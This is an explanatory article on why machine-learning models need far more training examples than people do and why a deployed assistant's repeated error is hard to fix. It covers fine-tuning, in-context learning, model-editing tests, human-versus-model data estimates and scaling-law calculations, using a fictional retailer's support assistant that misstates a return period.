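# Why machine-learning systems need so many examples, and why their repeated errors are hard to correct

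## What learning from few examples means, and what a correction must do

Sample efficiency describes how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task, from a stated starting point. The term comes from machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while a leading large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in tens to hundreds of trillions.

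A related difficulty appears once such a model is in use. It may repeat one narrow mistake, and a few corrections often fail to fix it, or fix it but make the model worse at something else. Both difficulties concern learning from few examples, but they involve different numbers, which are easy to confuse.

### An assistant with 12 logged corrections

The example used throughout is a fictional retailer that runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant consists of a language model, which the retailer rents from a supplier, and a page of instructions about tone and permitted subjects. Customers can return a new laptop within 30 days. The limit for a refurbished laptop has always been 14 days, but the assistant tells customers who ask about refurbished laptops that it is 30.

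Staff have caught this error 12 times. Each time, they logged the customer's question and the answer the assistant should have given. An input the system got wrong, paired with the correct output, is called a corrective example.

### How training changes a network

The model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that does arithmetic with them. Each weight controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*). The network takes in text as tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To produce a reply, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

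Training starts from random weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence with its last word missing, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random. For each example, a formula called the loss turns the network's error into a single number. Language models usually use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token:

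$$L(w) = -\ln p_w(\text{correct token})$$

Suppose the text is "Return limit for a refurbished laptop, in days: ___", and the network gives "30" a probability of 0.90 and "14" a probability of 0.05. The correct token is "14", so the loss is about 3.0. If the network had given "14" a probability of 0.90, the loss would have been about 0.1.

A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

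$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. One step might raise the probability of "14" from 0.05 to 0.06 and lower the loss from 3.0 to 2.8, and then the procedure moves to the next example. Each step only changes the network's numbers slightly; the procedure never writes down a rule that refurbished laptops have 14 days. The network uses the same numbers for every other prediction, so the steps have to be small, and a change meant for laptops can affect other predictions.

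### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the prompt

Developers apply this procedure in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict a very large body of data. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and their customers can use it too if the supplier allows it. If the retailer fine-tuned on its 12 corrective examples, the loss and gradient descent would work as before, but the weights would already encode English grammar and a good deal about how shops operate.

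A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. A model has a context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, which holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the software adds. Adding the line "Refurbished laptops: 14 days" to that window changes the probabilities for the next token, because the same arithmetic now runs on a different input. This is called in-context learning, and according to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. The effect lasts only as long as the line stays in the input.

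Once a model is in public use, its developer normally keeps the weights fixed. If a customer objects that the company's own website says 14 days, the assistant apologises and gives the right limit for the rest of the chat, because the objection is now part of its input. But the next customer's chat starts with the same weights and without the objection, so the assistant says "30 days" again. The model has only what it learned in pretraining and what is in its current input, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) compares to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person cannot form new memories.

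Products with a "memory" have the same limitation. Anthropic's assistant Claude stores notes from earlier chats in a separate database and looks them up, as Transformer describes, but its weights don't change. A complaint might still influence a later model through further training, though there is no assurance that it will fix this particular point. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out.

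Freezing the weights prevents two problems. If every chat changed them, hostile users could teach the model whatever they liked, and even well-meant updates tend to erase earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers are looking for ways around these problems. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) starts from the premise that existing models cannot effectively transfer what they learn in context into their long-term weights.

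### Sample efficiency needs a starting point

With this vocabulary the opening definition can become exact. Let err(*s*, *n*) be a learner's error rate on some task after *n* examples, when it began in state *s*. The number of examples it needs to reach a chosen error rate ε is

$$n(\varepsilon, s) = \min\{\, n : \mathrm{err}(s, n) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

and the smaller this number, the more sample-efficient the learner. For the retailer, ε might be one wrong answer per hundred questions about refurbished returns. The *s* in the formula is easy to leave out, and without it the number means nothing.

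A learner's starting state consists largely of its prior, which is everything it assumes or knows before it sees the examples, including whatever its design makes easy to learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that any measure of learning efficiency must control for priors and experience, because with unlimited amounts of either, a developer can produce high skill in a system that barely generalises. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* applies this point to neural networks. The same architecture can look extremely inefficient when it starts from random weights and very efficient when it adapts from a strong base model.

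People depend on prior knowledge in the same way. The essay describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues took a simple video game and removed the cues that players recognize from ordinary life. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks and hid the ladders in a busy background. When they masked the main visual cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Playing time is not quite the same as the number of examples, but the underlying game and the players' capacity to learn had not changed. They took longer because they could no longer use what they already knew.

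The term "one example" also needs a definition. Patel points out that in a common form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. One task may therefore count as one example or as a thousand.

### Three numbers under one name

"Examples needed" can mean the examples needed to learn from scratch, to change the weights of a trained model, or to learn within a single prompt.

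Training a model from scratch starts with random weights and takes trillions of tokens. The supplier has already done this training, so the retailer doesn't have to. The retailer can infer very little from the amount of data it took about how much 12 corrections will accomplish.

The figures for changing the weights of a trained model are far smaller. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50. (It also carries a notice that OpenAI is winding the service down and has closed it to new users.) The retailer's 12 corrections would meet the minimum but fall well short of the recommended 50. These are a vendor's rules of thumb for customising a model in general, not measurements of how many examples it takes to remove one error.

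A leading model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, and one line with the 14-day rule may be all that the assistant needs. But every request must include that line. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning* lists shorter prompts among the advantages of changing the weights instead, along with no longer having to fit the examples in the context window.

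The number of examples a model needs can depend on how it learns from them, even when the model and the tasks stay the same. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model at first solved 5.3% of a set of software repair tasks on a single try. With a record of earlier trials in its prompt, it solved 76.4%. When the researchers trained the content of those trials into the weights and removed the record, it solved 51.4%. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that also changes the weights, reached 17.7%, and only after about 505 samples per task. The tasks were a curated set and the knowledge gained was specific to each of them, so the percentages do not predict how a support assistant would perform.

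Some people argue that a network needs trillions of tokens to catch up with what evolution gave human beings. Patel replies that even if that were true, it would not explain why a pretrained model needs so much data for each additional skill. His reply concerns training the weights, so it is consistent with quick learning within a prompt.

### What counts as a repeated error

A repeated error is a mistake that a deployed system makes repeatedly on one recognisable kind of input. Twelve logged mistakes are not enough to establish one, because the software picks tokens partly at random and, as OpenAI notes, can answer the same question differently on different occasions. If the assistant had handled 10,000 questions about refurbished laptops and got only these 12 wrong, the error rate would be 0.12%, and the mistakes might be random slips. Staff can check by running each logged question again,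 say 20 times. A random slip will recur only occasionally, but in the retailer's case the assistant answers "30 days" on nearly every run.

An outdated answer recurs as persistently as one that was never true, and a customer could not tell the difference. The outdated answer was right when the developers gathered their training data, but the world has changed since, whereas the assistant's answer about refurbished laptops was never true. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates how a fact is corrected with an edit that changes the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. That edit is now out of date too, and whoever corrects a fact of this kind should expect to correct it again.

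A system can also work as its operator intended and still give bad answers. Suppose the retailer's instructions had told the assistant to keep replies short and quote only the shop's standard return period. The answer "30 days" would then result from a deliberate design choice that turned out badly. Training on the 12 corrections would push the model toward answers that conflict with its instructions, when the retailer only needed to rewrite a sentence in them.

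### Three tests of a correction

After trying to fix a real repeated error, the retailer needs to know whether the fix worked. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines what a correction must do. Every correction has a scope, the set of inputs whose answers it ought to change. The model should give the corrected answer for inputs within the scope and behave exactly as before on all others.

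Reliability is success on the cases the operator corrected. For example, the retailer asks the assistant a logged question again, "How long do I have to return a refurbished laptop?", and the answer should be 14 days. This is a low bar, since a system could meet it by memorising the answers to 12 questions.

A correction has generality if it also fixes other cases of the same error. A fair test question would be: "My reconditioned notebook arrived 20 days ago. Can I still send it back?" The customer uses neither "refurbished" nor "laptop", and the assistant can reach the right answer, no, only by applying the 14-day limit. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) observes that inputs within the scope can differ in grammar, genre or even language. Testing on such inputs exposes a fix that works for only one wording. Yao and colleagues found many existing tests too easy because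 the rewordings changed only a word or two. They added a measure called portability, which covers other names for the same thing, the same fact asked in reverse, and conclusions that follow from the fact in one step. Full generality includes these cases as well as rewordings.

Locality means that a correction leaves behaviour on unrelated cases unchanged. Suppose the retailer asks, "How long do I have to return a new laptop?" The system answered "30 days" before the fix and should give the same answer afterwards. The most revealing test questions are close to those the fix is meant to change. A fix that produced "14 days" whenever the word "laptop" appeared would not affect answers about delivery charges, but it would get this question wrong.

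As *HoReN* (2026) makes explicit, the locality score compares the edited model's answers with its answers before the edit, not with the correct ones. If the assistant was already wrong about headphones, it must give the same wrong answer to earn full marks. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell et al., 2021) used a finer measure, which compares the probabilities before and after the edit and so registers a shift even where the most likely answer has not changed.

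A fix can pass two of these tests almost perfectly and still be useless. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned part of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on a standard set of factual edits. Reliability was 99.90% and generality, tested on rewordings, was 97.53%. Locality was only 1.02%, meaning that the model changed its answer to nearly every question the edit should have left alone. GPT-J is small and old, so these figures may not hold for a current model, but an operator who retested only the corrected questions would have called the fix a success. The plain average of the three scores is about 66%, which obscures the locality failure. *HoReN* instead uses the geometric mean, the cube root of the scores' product, which is about 21% here.

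The timing of the tests also matters. In the usual procedure, as Yao and colleagues describe it, researchers make one edit, test it and undo it before trying the next. The retailer will keep its edits, so when it later corrects an error about headphones, the laptop fix has to survive that change too. The scores in *HoReN* are closer to what such an operator needs to know because they apply to the model after the whole series of edits.

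## How large the gap between human and machine learning is

Estimates of the gap range from about a thousandfold to about a millionfold. Most of that variation comes from differences in what people count for humans and for machines.

### Counting words and tokens

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates how many words a person takes in, starting from a rate of about 2,000 an hour, heard or read. Eighteen years at 15 waking hours a day is roughly 100,000 hours, or about 200 million words. (A token is often a little shorter than a word, but the difference is too small to matter here.) A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as large, and one of 100 trillion is 500,000 times as large. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", but a millionfold gap would require 200 trillion tokens.

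An older comparison found a narrower gap, mainly because the models were smaller. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that models receive four or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more language than children, and at least three orders more than the most literate adults. By Frank's estimates, a child who hears little speech may have taken in only 6 million words by the age of five, while a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million. Chinchilla, one of the models compared, learned from about a trillion tokens. The human figures have not changed since then, but training sets have grown at least tenfold, so by this measure the gap has widened.

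The figure of a thousand comes from an interview that Google recorded with four leaders of its Gemini models in May 2026. One of them said that human learning is "a thousand times better" than that of current language models, and compared a billion words in a human lifetime with "trillions" for a model. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes the remark to Noam Shazeer. The speaker may have been Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, because the transcript's speaker labels are unreliable (it gives the same joke about twins to two people). At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a billion words would take about 90 years, so the speaker was counting a whole life rather than a childhood, and was giving a round number in conversation.

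| Estimate | Words for a person | Tokens for a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 1 trillion | about 170,000 |
| Frank, 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 1 trillion | 2,500 |
| The Transcript Desk, Gemini interview | 1 billion | "trillions" | 1,000 or more |
| Patel, lower end | 200 million | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| Patel, upper end | 200 million | 100 trillion | 500,000 |

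These ratios compare the amount of data consumed, and they measure sample efficiency only if both learners reach the same level of performance, which they don't quite do. A leading model can answer questions on tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar, which hardly any one person can do, but it fails at things most adults find easy. Some of its trillions of tokens went toward that breadth. Frank raised a related problem, that researchers often test models on complex reasoning problems, while psychologists give children simple tasks and plenty of help.

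One way around this is to hold the amount of data constant and compare what each learner can do with it. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that Frank describes, asks entrants to train models on 10 million or 100 million words. Frank judged in 2023 that models trained on a human-sized amount of language produced incoherent text at best and could not learn from examples in a prompt, whereas a child who had heard far less could still learn the rules of a new board game at school. One partial exception already existed: small models did surprisingly well when trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. But those stories were written by a larger model that had itself been trained on far more language.

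### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio implies that people learn more from each example only if words and tokens fairly measure what each learner had to learn from, and if neither had a large head start. Critics dispute both assumptions.

Children learn from much more than language. A child usually hears the word "ladder" while looking at one, and perhaps while climbing it, but a model that learns only from text has to work out what a ladder is from the words around it. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the person's total is 10 billion to 100 billion tokens and the model's is 10 trillion to 100 trillion, the ratio drops to between 100 and 10,000. That range understates the gap if the model's total leaves out images, audio and video, which Gemini, for example, learns from as well as text.

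Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf miss a large part of this sensory stream and are just as intelligent as everyone else. If the billions of extra tokens were what made people learn so well, losing most of them should seriously impair learning. This is good evidence that vision doesn't explain the gap, since vision would make up most of any such count. It is weaker evidence against sensory experience in general, because a blind child still hears, touches things and moves around. Even a child who is both deaf and blind can handle objects and learn what happens when they fall. Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, but he gives no count, and a child in a signing household receives a great deal of language.

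The quality of the language may matter as well as the quantity. Frank notes that children hear much of their language in conversations they take part in, and that adults simplify their speech for them. A model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next and cannot ask what a word means, as a child can.

The dispute over whether people have a head start is mostly about evolution. In the Gemini interview, another participant objected that people are "pre-trained" through evolution, and the reply was that the "source code" is quite small. Patel makes the same argument with numbers. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than he says, about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of only four, which takes two bits to store. Patel puts the number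 of connections in the brain at 100 trillion. Even if the genome did nothing except describe them, it would have one bit for roughly every 17,000 connections, so evolution cannot have stored a trained network in the genome and passed it on.

The genome could still pass on a very good way of learning. Even a short description can greatly affect learning if it specifies how the parts of a network connect, or which outcomes count as errors. Patel accepts this, and thinks that evolution probably found good settings and loss functions, while the equivalent of training the weights happens during a person's life. Frank mentions two further proposals from developmental psychology: that infants are born with some core knowledge of objects, agents and events, or that the brain's layout leads them to acquire it quickly. So the genome's size rules out inherited memories of the world but leaves room for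 a strong prior. On this view, the human advantage is real, and part of it comes from the state in which people start learning.

Driving shows how much an estimate of the gap can depend on whether it counts the learner's earlier experience. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but already has about 16 years of experience with moving objects, distances and other people. Including those years, or around 88,000 waking hours, multiplies the teenager's data by more than 4,000. Patel claims that even then, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving systems. He doesn't show the calculation. If he means hours of experience, the companies would have needed roughly 90 million to 900 million hours.

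The comparison is also uneven because driverless cars must meet a much stricter standard than a new driver does. A company running them has to cover situations that a teenager with 20 hours of practice has never met and would sometimes handle badly. Some of the extra data is needed for those rare situations. Patel's robotics example avoids part of this problem, because robots have not yet reached the human standard. He says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. The person does have an advantage, though, because they already know what arms are for.

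Patel also argues that a much larger network would not close the gap. The argument is based on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size and its training data.

### A video game without its familiar cues

The video-game experiment described earlier comes from *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), which tested how much each kind of familiar cue helps players. The researchers built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Nobody told the players any of this. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways without changing its structure, its reward or the shortest route to the door. For each version they recruited 120 people online, none of whom had played another version.

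| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder given a different look | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
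| Real objects hidden among dummy blocks of different colours | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked together | about 20 minutes | about 40 |

The players' routes help explain their times. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did, because they had no visual clue that one object opened the other. The more general assumptions mattered most. People lost more time when they could not tell which things were objects, or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike, than when they only failed to recognise a key.

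With all the visual cues masked, players moved almost at random and visited nine times as many distinct positions as players of the original game. Many quit, so the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because the people who found the game hardest were presumably the most likely to quit, and because play was limited to 30 minutes.

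To check whether the redrawn games were simply more cluttered, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement-learning program that started from scratch. Masking what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could bear weight made no significant difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same visual detectors across the whole image and so has a built-in assumption about similarity. That assumption takes very little code to write, so it is a small example of how a short genome could still give a learner a useful prior.

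People finished the smaller game with about 3,000 key presses. When the researchers redrew it with unfamiliar textures, a second group needed about 6,500. The program needed about 4 million steps either way, so its disadvantage shrank from roughly 1,300 times to roughly 600. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from people learning better, because the players still had many other advantages, such as knowing that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left. The researchers built a harder game that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they had great trouble finishing it themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

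Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Trained models with a few examples

The program in that experiment started with no prior knowledge, so it is a poor guide to pretrained models. A fairer comparison for them is to give a person and a model the same few examples of something new and see what each learns from them.

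*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people with a language model on the number game, an established psychology task. The participant sees one to four numbers that belong to an unstated concept, then judges whether other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it too. After seeing 2, 4 and 6, a participant might accept 8 and reject 9. The human answers came from an existing public dataset. Bazigaran and Sohn asked o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, about all 100 numbers for each of 255 sets of examples, and repeated the whole process ten times.

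They compared both with a Bayesian model, a formula for how a learner should spread its belief over possible concepts *h* after seeing examples *X*:

$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(X \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The prior P(*h*) is how plausible the concept was before any examples. The likelihood P(*X* | *h*) is the chance of drawing these examples at random from the concept, and it favours small concepts. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so for the examples 2 and 8 the likelihood is (1/50)² under "even numbers" and (1/6)² under "powers of two", which is about 69 times higher. To judge a new number, the formula averages over all the concepts, weighted by belief, rather than choosing one.

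After a single example, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, while people also accepted some of its neighbours and other numbers that fitted a rule, such as multiples of 5. The model's answers moved closer to the formula with more examples, and with four they were about as close as people's. Over all the sets, the average distance from the formula, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini.

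The study attributes the weak start to judging concepts by likelihood alone. If the concept is "multiples of 10", the chance of drawing 10 as the example is one in ten, but if the concept is "just the number 10", drawing it is certain. A learner that ignores the prior will therefore always choose the narrowest concept and fail to generalise. A second, different number rules that concept out.

But one can doubt that this is a failure of learning. With one example there is no correct answer, and "only 10" is cautious, not wrong. The measure shows how closely o1-mini's guesses resemble the guesses people make, which is useful to know but is not the same as how many examples it needs to perform well. The model is also old. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, and the study itself calls for tests on newer ones. (The three other models it tried, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of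 Llama 3, did worse.)

A more recent test, ARC-AGI-3, does have right answers, and its result suggests the opposite. It is a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds benchmarks for machine intelligence. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The benchmark measures action efficiency, which depends on how many moves a player takes to complete each level. Moves are a reasonable stand-in for examples here, since the player learns something about how the game works from each one.

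To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't lower the standard. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, OpenAI's leading model used fewer moves than this baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than machines even after machines could solve the games.

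Astra has two headline scores on the benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes down. Astra scored 62.7% with it. The Provider Adapter harness, with which Astra scored 99.9%, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It keeps Astra's internal reasoning, which outsiders cannot read, from one move to the next, and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. The two scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons, but the Standard harness gave only 54.8% at the setting that produced 99.9%, so the settings do not explain the difference.

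The harness doesn't change the model's weights, yet Astra did far better when it kept more of what it had already worked out. Learning within a task therefore depends heavily on memory as well as on the network. The comparison with people uses the Provider Adapter harness, which seems fair because the human players also kept their memories between moves. The 96.0% figure does not apply to the lower score.

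Counting moves leaves out the computation that went into each one and any training before the game began. ARC Prize designed the games to require only basic knowledge of the world, but some are public, and a developer could train a model on similar ones. If OpenAI did so, Astra began with practice that most of the human testers lacked. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The result also concerns learning within a game, not learning that builds up over repeated attempts at a job. Even so, on a task that people and machines both had to work out from scratch, the best model now needs less experience than a typical successful person.

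### What a new skill costs

The gap in learning from scratch is therefore still very large, and the raw ratio of machine to human training data has increased as training sets have grown. The gap in learning within a prompt or a single task has narrowed, and in at least one kind of game it has reversed. There is less direct evidence about the gap when developers change a trained model's weights to add a lasting skill.

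Patel also believes that the gap is large. He writes that a pretrained model needs 100 professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person does not. He points out that companies supplying AI developers with training data advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, or for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He says that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who produce worked examples, explain their reasoning and write the criteria for marking the model's attempts. The industry earns billions of dollars a year from this work.

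That is evidence of what developers buy, which may be well above the minimum a model needs. Patel himself says that a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so it has little reason to economise on examples and good reason to pay for a slightly better result. The software-repair experiment described earlier suggests that changing weights can be an inefficient way to learn, but it had no human participants. To measure the gap, someone would have to teach the same new skill to people and to a trained model of similar starting competence, then count the examples each needed to reach the same error rate.

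A new employee who hears once that refurbished laptops have a 14-day limit will probably remember it next week, but the retailer's assistant needs the rule in its input every time.

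## Why training needs so many examples, and what lowers the need

A learner needs few examples when it has few possibilities left to choose between. The new employee already knows what a laptop, a refund and a deadline are, and only has to learn which number of days applies, so one sentence is enough. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of that from its examples.

### Counting the candidate rules

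Statistical learning theory expresses this as a formula. Suppose a learner has a finite set *H* of candidate rules, each of which gives an answer for every input, and one of which is always right. The learner sees *m* random examples and picks any rule that fits them all. It may pick a bad rule, one that fits the examples by luck but would be wrong on more than a fraction ε of future inputs.

A bad rule gets each random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits all *m* is below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are fewer than |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that even one of them fits every example is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

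$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Setting ε = δ = 0.05 requires at least a 95% chance that the learner finds a rule that is right at least 95% of the time. About 200 examples are enough if the learner chooses among 1,000 rules, and about 1,450 are enough for 2^100 rules, a number with 31 digits. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples.

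This version treats all the rules alike. A learner can instead start with a prior, which gives each rule a probability, and choose the most probable rule that fits the examples. In the formula, ln(1/*P*) then replaces ln|*H*|, where *P* is the prior probability of the right rule, so the learner needs fewer examples when *P* is higher. If *P* is one half, about 74 examples suffice, however many other rules there are. If *P* is 2^−1000, the formula gives about 13,900.

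For large networks the formula gives numbers that are far too high. Every setting of the weights counts as a rule, so a network with *N* weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16*N*) of them, and the same ε and δ lead to about 222 examples per weight. In one experiment, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a network with 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens. The formula would call for more than 300 billion examples. But with the right training settings, this network predicted unseen text better than smaller ones trained on the same tokens. (The comparison is rough, because no rule predicts text perfectly and neighbouring tokens are not independent, but dropping those assumptions makes the required number larger still.)

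The bound is so loose because it covers the worst case, in which the learner might pick any setting of the weights that fits the training examples. In practice, many settings behave almost identically, and gradient descent reaches some far more readily than others. These tendencies are part of the network's prior, and researchers can estimate them only roughly.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

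The no-free-lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s, explains why every learner needs a prior. Suppose a shop sells ten products, each of which is either returnable or not, and a learner knows the answer for eight. There are four possible combinations for the other two. If all four are equally likely, any guess gets one of the two products right on average, even if the first eight were all returnable. The general result is that all learners do equally well on inputs they have not seen, when averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs.

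So examples alone never justify a prediction about a new case. Some learning methods can still be better than others in practice, because shops do not set their policies at random and similar products usually have similar rules. The theorem also allows for a general-purpose learner, as long as its tasks share some regularities. It does not predict how large the gap between people and machines should be, since both have priors.

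A learner can learn from much less data by carefully considering more possibilities. The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. One reader commented under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that this procedure needs little data unless what it is learning is truly complex, but needs infinite computation.

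Another comment there cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers wrote some general human assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program by hand. The program then learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people. Someone objected that this was not deep learning and so had no bearing on what neural networks can do. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that good assumptions can explain much of the efficiency that people might credit to a superior way of learning.

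### A formula for size and data

Theory doesn't predict how much data a real network will need, so researchers measure it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models in 2022, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that this formula described the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the average loss per token, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from having limited data.

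Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants by refitting the formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours of a published chart. They found that the original team's software had stopped before it reached the best fit. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted constants give about 20.

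The formula also shows why training takes so many examples. With the refitted β of 0.366, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes about 6.7 times as much data, and halving it again takes 44 times as much as at the start. With the original β of 0.285, the first halving alone takes 11 times as much. Each further halving multiplies the data needed again, partly because much of what remains to be learned is rare.

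### How much data a larger network would save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that even giving a model unlimited weights would cut the training data it needs only about tenfold.

Training takes computation roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the network 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. At the best balance, the small gain from extra size exactly cancels the small loss from missing data, which means that

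$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The loss from limited size is then β/α times the loss from limited data, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) *B*/*D*^β. Now suppose the developer could have unlimited weights. The loss from limited size would disappear, and the loss from limited data could grow to fill the whole amount without making the model any worse. If *D*′ is the smaller quantity of data that this takes, then

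$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The saving is about 8.5-fold with the original constants and about 7-fold with the refit ones, so Patel's tenfold figure is close. The saving depends only on the exponents, not on *A*, *B* or *E*.

Those exponents depend on the formula being right, and it has a known fault. It adds the two losses together, as if the value of more data did not depend on the size of the network. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on two collections of training runs, 404 that other researchers had published under the name Farseer and 134 that they carried out themselves at Meta (SK-Grid). The additive formula erred most where size and data were out of balance, which is exactly the case that Patel's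 argument concerns. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the two losses to a power:

$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

The power changes the loss but not which combinations of size and data give equal losses, so the expression for the saving still holds. That expression gives these results for the various fits.

| Fit | α | β | Data saved by unlimited weights |
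|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, additive, Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Videau and colleagues, with the power, Farseer | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, additive, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, with the power, SK-Grid | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

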